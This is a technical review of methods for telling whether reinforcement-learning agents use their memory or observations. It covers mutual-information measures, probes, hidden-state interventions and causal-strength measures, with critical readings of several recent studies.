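During training, the memory score falls in Simple Reference and rises in Speaker-Listener. Observation-action relevance is 0.19 for recurrent MAPPO in Simple Reference. For feed-forward IPPO, it is substantially higher in Simple Spread than in Simple Reference.

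Simple Spread has the highest memory score and the smallest gain, while Speaker-Listener has the largest gain. This is weak evidence against the measure, because each task has its own reward scale. A gain of 2.50 in one task could be a greater improvement than a gain of 14.84 in another. A fair comparison would need a common scale, such as the gain divided by the difference in reward between a random policy and a very good one.

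The statistical significance of a gain does not depend on the reward scale, so it allows a better comparison. On the SMAX map 3s5z, recurrent MAPPO has a memory score of 0.05, and memory reliably raises the return. On the Overcooked V2 layout "asymmetric advantages", the score is 0.43, but the median return is 20 points lower with memory than without it. A high score therefore does not identify the tasks where memory helps, at least across benchmarks. Estimation error may be part of the reason. Another reason is that relevance is averaged over all steps, while the return may depend on only a few.

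Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents in Simple Reference default to reactive behaviour because the goal information is available at every step. Yet recurrent policies reliably earn more reward there than non-recurrent ones. A small amount of memory may be enough to produce this gain, or the gain may come partly from training.

The training settings make the second explanation credible. By default, feed-forward MAPPO trained on 128 parallel copies of each MPE task and recurrent MAPPO on 16. Both trained for 10 million steps in total and collected 128 steps from each copy before updating the policy, so the recurrent agents had about 4,900 rounds of updates and the feed-forward agents about 610. Tao and colleagues found that the number of parallel copies can change scores considerably. Feed-forward and recurrent IPPO both used 16 copies, but the paper reports one gain per task, not separate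 gains for IPPO and MAPPO.

### The observation-noise test

If an agent's actions depend strongly on its observations, making those observations less accurate should affect its performance. Tessera and colleagues tested this with feed-forward IPPO agents in Simple Spread and Simple Reference. They added Gaussian noise to each component of the observation in proportion to how much that component normally varied, up to half its standard deviation.

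The return fell more in Simple Spread, the task with the higher observation-action relevance. This agrees with the measure, but with only two tasks to compare, a measure with no predictive value would order them correctly half the time. The tasks also have different reward scales and may require different levels of precision, so a larger fall in return does not necessarily mean that the agent relied more on its observations.

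There is another possible explanation, which applies to feed-forward policies in general. For these policies, normalised observation-action relevance is

1 − ℍ(A|O) / ℍ(A)

and ℍ(A|O) is simply the policy's own randomness. A low score therefore means that the policy often chooses different actions after the same observation. Sensor noise may do less damage to such a policy because its actions are already noisy.

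A much stronger test would be to repeat the experiment on all 37 tasks and compare the proportion of return lost with the relevance scores. Tessera and colleagues caution that high mutual information does not guarantee sensitivity to noise. History-action relevance was also not examined in the original experiment, since the agents had no memory.

### Earlier measurements on two of the same games

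*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera et al., 2025) measured I(O;A) and I(H;A), without conditioning the second on the observation, first in the four-agent prediction game described earlier. At each step, an agent observes its two neighbours' previous actions, then chooses its own action and predicts those of the other three agents. Each of these four choices has four options, giving 4⁴ = 256 combinations, so the mutual information can be at most 8 bits.

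When all four agents learned together, both measures were low compared with this maximum. The researchers then replaced two of the trained agents with partners that followed fixed cycles of actions. The average return fell by more than half, to 4.80 for recurrent policies and 4.04 for feed-forward ones, which suggests that the agents' routine worked only with their original partners.

Finally, they trained new agents alongside the fixed partners, whose cycles started at a random point in each episode. The agents now had to work out from their observations where each partner was in its cycle. Recurrent policies learned to do this, feed-forward policies did worse, and agents without observations failed. I(O;A) and I(H;A) were both clearly higher than before.

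The measures therefore change in the expected direction when a task starts to require observations. But comparing them with 8 bits mixes how much the actions vary with how much they depend on observation or memory. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the actions, so it is low for agents that follow a fixed routine and hardly vary their actions, even if the policy would react to an unfamiliar observation. The rise in I(H;A) does not by itself show that the agents used memory, because the updated hidden state also contains the current observation. The better evidence for memory is that recurrent policies outperformed feed-forward ones.

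The 2025 paper also gives results for Hanabi and for SMAC-v2, the StarCraft benchmark that the SMAX V2 tasks are based on. In SMAC-v2, I(O;A) was about 22% of its theoretical maximum and I(H;A) about 33%. In Hanabi, I(O;A) was 69% and I(H;A) was 32%.

The Hanabi figures appear to conflict with the data-processing inequality, which implies that the true I(H;A) for the updated hidden state is at least as high as I(O;A). The measured I(H;A) is less than half the measured I(O;A). Unless the two numbers came from different policies, or the researchers saved the hidden state before its update, at least one estimate must be wrong. The estimate of I(H;A) is an obvious candidate because the hidden state has 128 units.

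The 2026 study's Hanabi scores for normalised observation-action relevance are between 0.10 and 0.14, compared with 0.69 in the 2025 study. Both studies trained two-player agents for 10 billion steps with networks of 128 units. The change in normalisation should have raised the score. The 2025 study used the entropy of equally likely actions as the maximum for SMAC-v2, and if it did the same for Hanabi, the actual entropy used in 2026 can only be smaller. The agents may have learned different strategies, but it seems at least as likely that the researchers recorded or estimated the information differently.

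The results for the StarCraft task agree much better. For the version with five units per team, the 2026 scores for IPPO are 0.29 without memory and 0.33 with it, compared with 22% in 2025. Here the 2026 scores are higher, as the change in normalisation would produce.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same estimators, those of Kraskov and Ross, to study what a network's features represent. The networks compute these features from the current observation, so the measurements do not separate reliance on observation from reliance on memory.

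### State and action information during training

Mutual information between states and actions can also show how a policy changes during training. In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) followed a simulated robot arm for 200,000 training steps as it learned to reach a target. The policy was a feed-forward network trained with PPO. They divided the three-dimensional distance to the target into 1,000 states and the arm's movements into 343 actions, and estimated all probabilities by counting.

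| Quantity (bits) | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| State entropy, ℍ(S) | 3.39 | 4.44 |
| Action entropy, ℍ(A) | 8.37 | 6.68 |
| Mutual information, I(S;A) | 0.84 | 2.83 |

Over the same period, the average episode shortened from about 450 steps to about four. The final I(S;A) of 2.83 bits is 42% of the action entropy of 6.68 bits. Knowing the state therefore leaves 3.85 bits of uncertainty about the action, as much as in a random choice among about 14 equally likely actions. Reid and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the policy became nearly deterministic. They also infer that the state determines almost two-thirds of the choice of action, but they get that share (64%) by dividing I(S;A) by the state entropy, when the relevant denominator is the action entropy.

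Part of this uncertainty arises because each estimate includes every step since training began, so the final value describes a mixture of all the policies the agent had during training, including the early, nearly random ones. The agent's performance levelled off after about 75,000 steps, while I(S;A) continued to rise from about 2.5 to 2.83 bits. I(S;A) could have kept rising even if the policy had stopped changing, because the early steps made up a shrinking share of the data.

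The starting value of 0.84 bits is probably too high. A state entropy of 3.39 bits requires at least 11 different states. By the Miller–Madow correction, an agent that chose among 343 actions independently of 11 states would still have an estimated mutual information of about (10 × 342)/(2 × 5,000) = 0.34 nats, or 0.49 bits, over the first 5,000 steps. More than half of the starting value could be estimation error. This error is much smaller with 200,000 steps, so the true increase may be larger than reported.

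Reid and colleagues also propose using mutual information to diagnose faults. They froze the trained policy, ran it for 20,000 steps, and added noise with a variance of 0.1 to either its observations or its actions halfway through. With S′ for the next state, the changes were:

| Change in bits | Noise in observations | Noise in actions |
|---|---|---|
| I(S;A) | −0.058 | +0.003 |
| I(A;S′) | −0.668 | −0.177 |
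| I(S,A;S′) | −0.589 | −0.119 |
| I(S;S′) | −1.83 | −0.80 |

They argue that the pattern of changes can distinguish a faulty sensor from a faulty motor. The abstract reports that sensor noise produces "pronounced drops in state-action coupling", but I(S;A) fell by only 0.058 bits. They calculated these values from windows of 2,000 steps, in which the agent visited about 27 states and initially used about 150 different actions. There are therefore about 4,050 possible state-action pairs, twice the number of steps, so the counting bias is probably much larger than 0.058 bits. The bias would not cancel in a before-and-after comparison either, because the number of different actions fell to about 61.

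The other three measures fell much further with sensor noise, but how far they fall also depends on how severe the fault is. When Reid and colleagues increased the variance of the action noise to 1.0, I(S;S′) dropped by 1.32 bits instead of 0.80, closer to the 1.83-bit drop for sensor noise. A severe motor fault might therefore resemble a milder sensor fault on this measure. Equal variances also don't make the two faults equally severe. If the observations are in metres, a variance of 0.1 means a standard deviation of 32 centimetres in a workspace one metre wide.

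Reid and colleagues give detailed results for only one of four training runs, but report that the others showed the same patterns. They note that their method assumes a fully observable state and that reliable estimates are hard to get in high-dimensional continuous spaces. With a recurrent policy and partial observations, a fall in I(O;A) would be harder to interpret, because either a failed sensor or greater reliance on memory could cause it.

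## Whether measured dependence shows that the agent uses the information

An agent's hidden state may contain the colour of a door that the agent passed earlier, even if the colour doesn't affect what the agent does and the agent would do just as well without it. The hidden state carries information about the door if someone could predict the colour from it. The agent uses that information if changing it would change the agent's actions. The task needs the information if no policy without it could earn as much reward.

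An agent can carry information it never uses, such as a random bit that its policy ignores. It can also use information that the task doesn't need. In the wide-corridor T-maze, for example, Déletang and colleagues' LSTM agent relied on its memory, but an agent with no memory reached the correct end almost as often.

### What follows from exact values

Suppose first that there is no estimation error, and let H be the hidden state before the update. I(H;A|O) is zero for a policy that ignores its memory, as it is for a feed-forward policy. A positive value therefore proves that the policy depends on its memory, under two conditions.

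One condition is that O and H include everything the network receives. Suppose a network receives its previous action as an input and repeats it. If the researcher leaves that input out of O, the hidden state can still predict the current action because it influenced the previous action. I(H;A|O) can therefore be positive even though the policy no longer uses its hidden state.

The other condition is that the policy's randomness is independent of the hidden state. Some robots explore with noise that drifts slowly instead of being drawn anew at every step. Earlier noise pushes the robot and the hidden state records the push, so the hidden state helps to predict the current noise. A reactive robot could therefore get a positive score.

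Even when both conditions hold, a positive value applies to the hidden state as a whole. If the hidden state contains both a cue and the agent's position, either could be responsible for the positive value.

The one-bit agent whose memory copies its observation showed that a value of zero does not prove that the policy ignores its memory. I(O;A) can also be positive when the policy ignores its observation. For example, a robot arm might replay a fixed sequence of movements while its controller ignores the camera. The camera image shows where the arm is in the sequence and therefore predicts the next movement, so I(O;A) could equal the full entropy of the action. A positive I(O;A|H) would prove that the policy uses its observation, under the same two conditions.

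All these values also depend on what happened during the rollouts. If a robot stops at red lights but every light in the recording was green, the measured mutual information between the lights and its actions is zero. In *Quantifying Causal Influences* (2013), Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish factual influence, which depends on how often each input occurred, from potential influence, which they measure by the highest mutual information that any distribution of inputs could produce. They prefer the factual version because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data.

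### Information about the state of the environment

Lambrechts and colleagues measured the mutual information between an agent's hidden state and its belief, which is the probability of each possible environment state given the history. They trained five types of recurrent network to predict the future reward of each action, and estimated the mutual information with MINE at intervals during training. Besides T-mazes, they used Mountain Hike, in which an agent crosses a mountainous map and observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude. In Varying Mountain Hike, the agent also doesn't know which way it is facing.

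The information and the return rose together:

| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, corridor length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, corridor length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze, length 50, 30% of moves random | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

MINE's estimates can be badly wrong, but the deterministic T-mazes provide a check. With the shorter corridor, the belief's entropy is 6.67 bits, and the estimates for the best policies reached about 6.5 bits. With the longer one, the entropy is 7.66 bits, and the estimates reached about 7.0 bits.

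The correlations combine measurements from the whole of training, so they partly reflect that return and mutual information both increase as a network learns. Even at the same point in training, network types with higher returns tended to have higher mutual information. But a network that learns faster could improve in both without one improvement causing the other.

In both deterministic T-mazes, no network with less than about 5 bits reached the maximum return, but the best policy needs to remember only one bit, which way to turn. Most of the other bits concern the agent's position.

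The networks probably tracked their position because of how they were trained. They learned to predict discounted reward, and with a discount of 2% per step, a reward of 4 at the end of a 50-cell corridor is worth only about 1.5 at the start. Predicting this value requires information about how far the agent has walked, although the best action is the same in every corridor cell. Lambrechts and colleagues also note that predicting values generally requires more information than acting optimally.

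In another experiment, they added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the hidden state's information about the relevant variables increased and its information about the irrelevant ones decreased. With four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, however, the hidden state still carried more information about them than about the relevant ones, because their entropy was high. Ranking the variables by bits would have wrongly suggested that the agent relied most on the irrelevant ones. Both amounts of information continued to change long after the agent had reached the best policy.

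Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that, for continuous control, a hidden state needs to represent only the part of the belief on which the best action depends. This part is the value gradient, which describes how much the expected future cost would change if each state variable changed slightly.

Six types of recurrent network were trained to stabilise an oscillating system that they observed only partially. When they were trained on reward alone, a linear model could recover the system's state from the hidden state well, with R² between 0.81 and 0.96 (1 is perfect). It could also recover the value gradient, with R² between 0.73 and 0.91. A linear model given the true state predicted the value gradient with an R² of about 0.87, and only one network type clearly exceeded this. Most of the networks therefore tracked the state, but this test did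 not detect that they represented anything more specific to the decision.

### Probes

Leeftink and colleagues' linear models are probes, which are simple models trained to predict a variable from the hidden state. Probes are easier to use on large hidden states than mutual information estimators, but they detect only information in a form they can decode. A linear probe, for instance, can't recover the XOR of two independent bits from those bits.

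Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, probed a simulated drone that had to reach a destination without hitting other aircraft. It observed its destination for 5 steps, then lost sight of it for 40, and its information about other aircraft was often out of date. The policy used an LSTM with 64 units. The researchers fitted linear probes on 250 simulated flights and tested them on another 250, using a score on which 1 is perfect:

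| Variable | Score |
|---|---|
| Next action | 0.91 |
| Current position | 0.80–0.86 |
| Current distance to the nearest aircraft | 0.72 |
| Position and nearest distance 10 steps ago | 0.72–0.84 |
| Position and nearest distance 30 steps ago | 0.55–0.64 |
| Nearest distance 10 or 30 steps ahead | 0.70 and 0.69 |

Conrad and colleagues interpret the scores for past variables as a gradually fading memory. The position scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the drone's observation includes its distances to the boundaries of the area, which reveal its current position. At 1.5 metres per second, the drone can't have been more than 1.5 metres away 10 steps earlier, which is a short distance in an area 20 metres wide. A probe could therefore estimate the earlier position quite well from the current observation alone. Fitting the same probe to the observation and comparing the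 scores would show how much memory adds.

The high score for the next action is weak evidence of which information the agent uses, since the policy computes its action from this hidden state. Low scores also need careful interpretation. The probes recovered less information after a supervisor had temporarily taken control of the drone, but Conrad and colleagues point out that the network may have stored the information in a different form instead of losing it.

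### Changing the hidden state or the observation

To find out whether an agent uses information, a researcher can change it and see what the agent does. An intervention on memory has four steps:

1. Choose a recorded step and keep its observation oₜ.
2. Replace the hidden state hₜ₋₁. One can reset it to its starting value, swap it with a hidden state from another rollout, or perturb it by adding noise or shifting it in a chosen direction.
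3. Run the network's update and policy again, and save the new action probabilities.
4. Compare them with the original ones, and repeat this at many steps.

To test the observation, the researcher changes oₜ and leaves hₜ₋₁ alone.

A convenient score is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the policy switches to entirely different actions. In the one-cell T-maze, replacing a left cue with a right cue at the junction changes the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), which gives a score of 0.8. The same swap in the corridor gives a score of 0. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is an alternative that gives a score in bits.

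This calculation uses the network's own action probabilities, so a hidden state with 128 units is no harder to handle than one with 2. It also identifies the one-bit agent whose memory copies its observation, because changing the stored bit changes that agent's action and changing the observed bit does not.

Adding noise to the observations throughout an episode also corrupts a recurrent agent's hidden state, so the agent may perform worse because of its current observation, its memory, or both. Tessera and colleagues avoided this ambiguity because they added noise only to the observations of feed-forward policies. For a recurrent policy, changing the observation at a single step separates the effect of the current observation from the effect of memory.

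Researchers can also let the episode continue after an intervention to measure its effect on the return. If they use the same random numbers for the original and altered episodes, any difference must come from the intervention. But later differences no longer reflect memory alone, since different actions lead to different observations. Conrad and colleagues observed this after supervisors took control of their drone. When they gave interrupted and uninterrupted copies of the network identical observations, the difference between their hidden states shrank steadily. In simulated flights, it shrank much less, because each drone followed its own path.

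### What pushing an agent revealed

Déletang and colleagues' wide-corridor T-maze, with grass or sand as the cue, shows why rollouts can be insufficient. Until the researchers pushed them, the LSTM agent and the memoryless agent looked almost the same:

| Behaviour | LSTM agent | Memoryless agent |
|---|---|---|
| On the left side midway, after grass | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| On the right side midway, after sand | 0.996 | 0.985 |
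| Reached the left end, after grass | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Reached the right end, after sand | 0.996 | 0.977 |

Both agents walked on the side where they would later turn, so their position midway predicted the final choice almost perfectly, whether or not they relied on it.

If we treat the position as the observation and the final choice as the action, these probabilities imply that the LSTM agent's history-action relevance is at most about 0.1 bits, compared with zero for the memoryless agent. A difference that small would be easy to miss, even though the LSTM agent depended on its memory and the other agent had none. The push revealed this dependence because it made the position and the cue disagree.

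Déletang and colleagues used the same approach to find out which part of an observation an agent uses. They used another T-maze, with a reward pill at one end. They trained one agent only in mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. They trained a second agent on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes that followed the first agent's training pattern, both agents found the pill at least 98.7% of the time.

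When the researchers placed the pill at random, the first agent went to the correct end about half the time and the second 99.6% of the time. When they changed the floor instead, the first agent followed the floor and the second ignored it. In the original mazes, the floor and the pill gave the same information about the action, so no measure based on rollouts from those mazes could have revealed the difference.

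### Editing a decoded direction

An intervention can also test whether an agent uses the information a probe has found. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents to control simple machines with a few hidden states. Each machine changes state according to the symbols it receives. The agent sees every symbol, chooses about half of them, and earns a reward if the machine finishes in an accepting state. In one task, the sequence must end with 101.

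The probes could read the machine's state clearly from the hidden states of agents that performed poorly, so these agents had the relevant information but did not use it well. In a task where the sequence had to end with 1000, the probe was 62 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common state, but the agent achieved only 41% of the best possible success rate.

Allchin then edited the hidden activations along the direction that the probe associated with the state. If the agent used this information, its preferred action should change to the one appropriate for the new state. As a control, Allchin made edits of the same size in a random direction. In the 101 task, edits along the probe's direction produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases across five training runs, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits. Three of the runs were above the random level and two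 were not. In seven policies that had also learned to predict the machine's state during training, edits along the probe's direction produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits.

The successful edits show that the information affects these agents' actions. The two runs in which editing had no effect don't prove that the information was unused, since a network can store the same information in several directions and its policy may depend on one that the probe did not use. Swapping the entire hidden state avoids this problem but does not show which part of the memory matters.

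### Hidden states that never occur

The main objection to interventions is that they can put the network in a situation that never occurs in normal operation. A policy may respond strangely to a hidden state full of random noise, and that response would not show how it normally uses its memory. Resetting the hidden state has a similar problem, because the starting state is normal at the beginning of an episode but may never occur halfway through.

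Conrad and colleagues found that resetting the drone's memory after an interruption increased collisions. They attribute this to the loss of useful information. Having an empty memory in mid-flight was also unfamiliar to the agent, which could have contributed.

More realistic swaps reduce the problem. In another test, the researchers transplanted the hidden and cell states from a drone that had just regained control after an interruption into a matching drone that had flown without an interruption, leaving the second drone's position and observation unchanged. Its collision rate increased by 4.6%, so the altered memory was harmful even without the change of course that the interruption had caused. This result is more convincing than one from random noise because the network itself had produced the transplanted memory. Still, that memory came from a different flight path, so the combination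 of memory and position may have been unusual.

A researcher can make swaps more realistic by exchanging hidden states only between steps with similar observations. But this realism has a drawback, which a formal measure of causal influence shows.

### Measuring causal influence in bits

Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of a causal connection by cutting it. They imagine each connection as a wire, cut the wire, and feed the open end with random values that have the same overall frequencies as the original signal. In practice, one can get such values by shuffling the recorded ones. Applied to memory, the measure is

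causal strength = average of D( π(·|o,h) ‖ average over h′ of π(·|o,h′) )

Here h is the actual hidden state before the update, and h′ runs over the hidden states from all recorded steps. D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the one-cell T-maze, the result is 0.265 bits. This equals the history-action relevance because the stored cue is independent of the observation.

If h′ instead comes only from steps with the same observation, the formula gives exactly I(H;A|O). Janzing and colleagues describe this as the difference between cutting a connection and ignoring it. They also prove how the two results are related:

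causal strength = I(H;A|O) + average of D( p(·|o) ‖ average over h′ of π(·|o,h′) )

The last term is never negative, so the true history-action relevance never exceeds the causal strength of memory. It can be much lower when observation and memory usually agree.

The more closely the swapped hidden states fit the observation, the closer the result comes to history-action relevance. An agent whose memory copies its observation then scores zero again, because no swap that fits the observation changes the stored bit. Discovering that this agent relies on its memory requires a swap that makes the memory disagree with the observation, which never happened in the rollouts.

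Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, had proposed another measure based on interventions. Their information flow from memory to action is the mutual information between the two when a researcher sets both the observation and the memory. One of their examples fits an agent whose observation and memory always contain the same random bit. As long as the two agree, the agent's action copies that bit. The table gives three rules for what it does when they disagree, with all values in bits:

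| If memory and observation disagree | I(M;A\|O) | Information flow from memory | Causal strength of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow memory | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Act at random | 0 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Follow observation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three agents produce identical rollouts, so no analysis of the rollouts could distinguish them. The two causal measures differ for the agent that acts at random because information flow averages over all the combinations the researcher sets, while causal strength averages over those that occurred in the rollouts.

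Janzing and colleagues criticise information flow because it can depend on how the two inputs influence each other. If setting the observation also determines the memory, the information flow from memory is zero because memory can no longer vary. For a recurrent agent, this is another reason to use the hidden state from before the update, which the current observation cannot affect.

Neither measure divides the action's information between the sources. For the XOR agent, observation and memory each have a causal strength of 1 bit, although the action has only 1 bit of entropy. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that Janzing and colleagues never intended causal strength to measure contributions. When researchers cut both connections, they have to shuffle observations and hidden states separately. If the two always match and researchers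 shuffle them together, an XOR agent still outputs 0, and neither input seems to matter.

In *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, Ay (2021) instead proposes redefining mutual information and conditional mutual information so that they depend only on distinctions connected to the channel.

For many natural systems, researchers can't know what would happen with combinations of inputs that never occur. An agent is a program, so they can run it on those combinations. Whether the result matters depends on how people will use the agent. If a sensor might fail, observation and memory could well disagree, so the causal strength of memory is relevant. If the agent will only meet situations like those in the rollouts, history-action relevance describes how much its memory adds in practice.

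### Whether the task needs memory

Interventions on a trained agent do not show what its task requires. A policy can depend on a stored copy of something it could have observed directly. Resetting its memory would then ruin its performance, even though a feed-forward policy could solve the task.

The usual evidence comes from training policies without memory. Conrad and colleagues' memoryless drone succeeded only about 10% of the time with three other aircraft, while the recurrent policy passed a 75% threshold at every stage of training and progressed to ten. Earlier comparisons showed that differences in training can produce gaps in return, but this gap is large and has an obvious explanation, since the drone can't see its destination most of the time. A successful memoryless policy is more conclusive, because even one proves that the task does not require internal memory for that level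 of performance.

For very small tasks, researchers can calculate the best possible return, which let Allchin find cases where agents failed to learn useful information. Among 103 machines in which no symbol ever merges two states, the probe failed to recover the state adequately in 86. One such machine tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even, so an agent has to keep a running count. Separate supervised training confirmed that the networks were large enough to represent these states, so the reinforcement learning caused the failures. Most of these agents also earned little reward. Across all tasks, the probe failed in 106, and only two of these had agents that achieved at least 85% of the best possible success rate. The agents in those two tasks may have found a shortcut or stored the state in a form that the probe could not read.

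The following table matches each claim to the evidence for it:

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden state carries certain information | A probe, or mutual information with that variable | The probe or estimator misses information |
| The action depends on memory | Positive history-action relevance, or swapped hidden states | Estimation error, or unfamiliar combinations |
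| The action depends on particular information in memory | Edits to that information, compared with random edits of equal size | The network stores the information elsewhere too |
| The task needs memory | The best return without memory, calculated or approached by training | Poor training of the memoryless policy |
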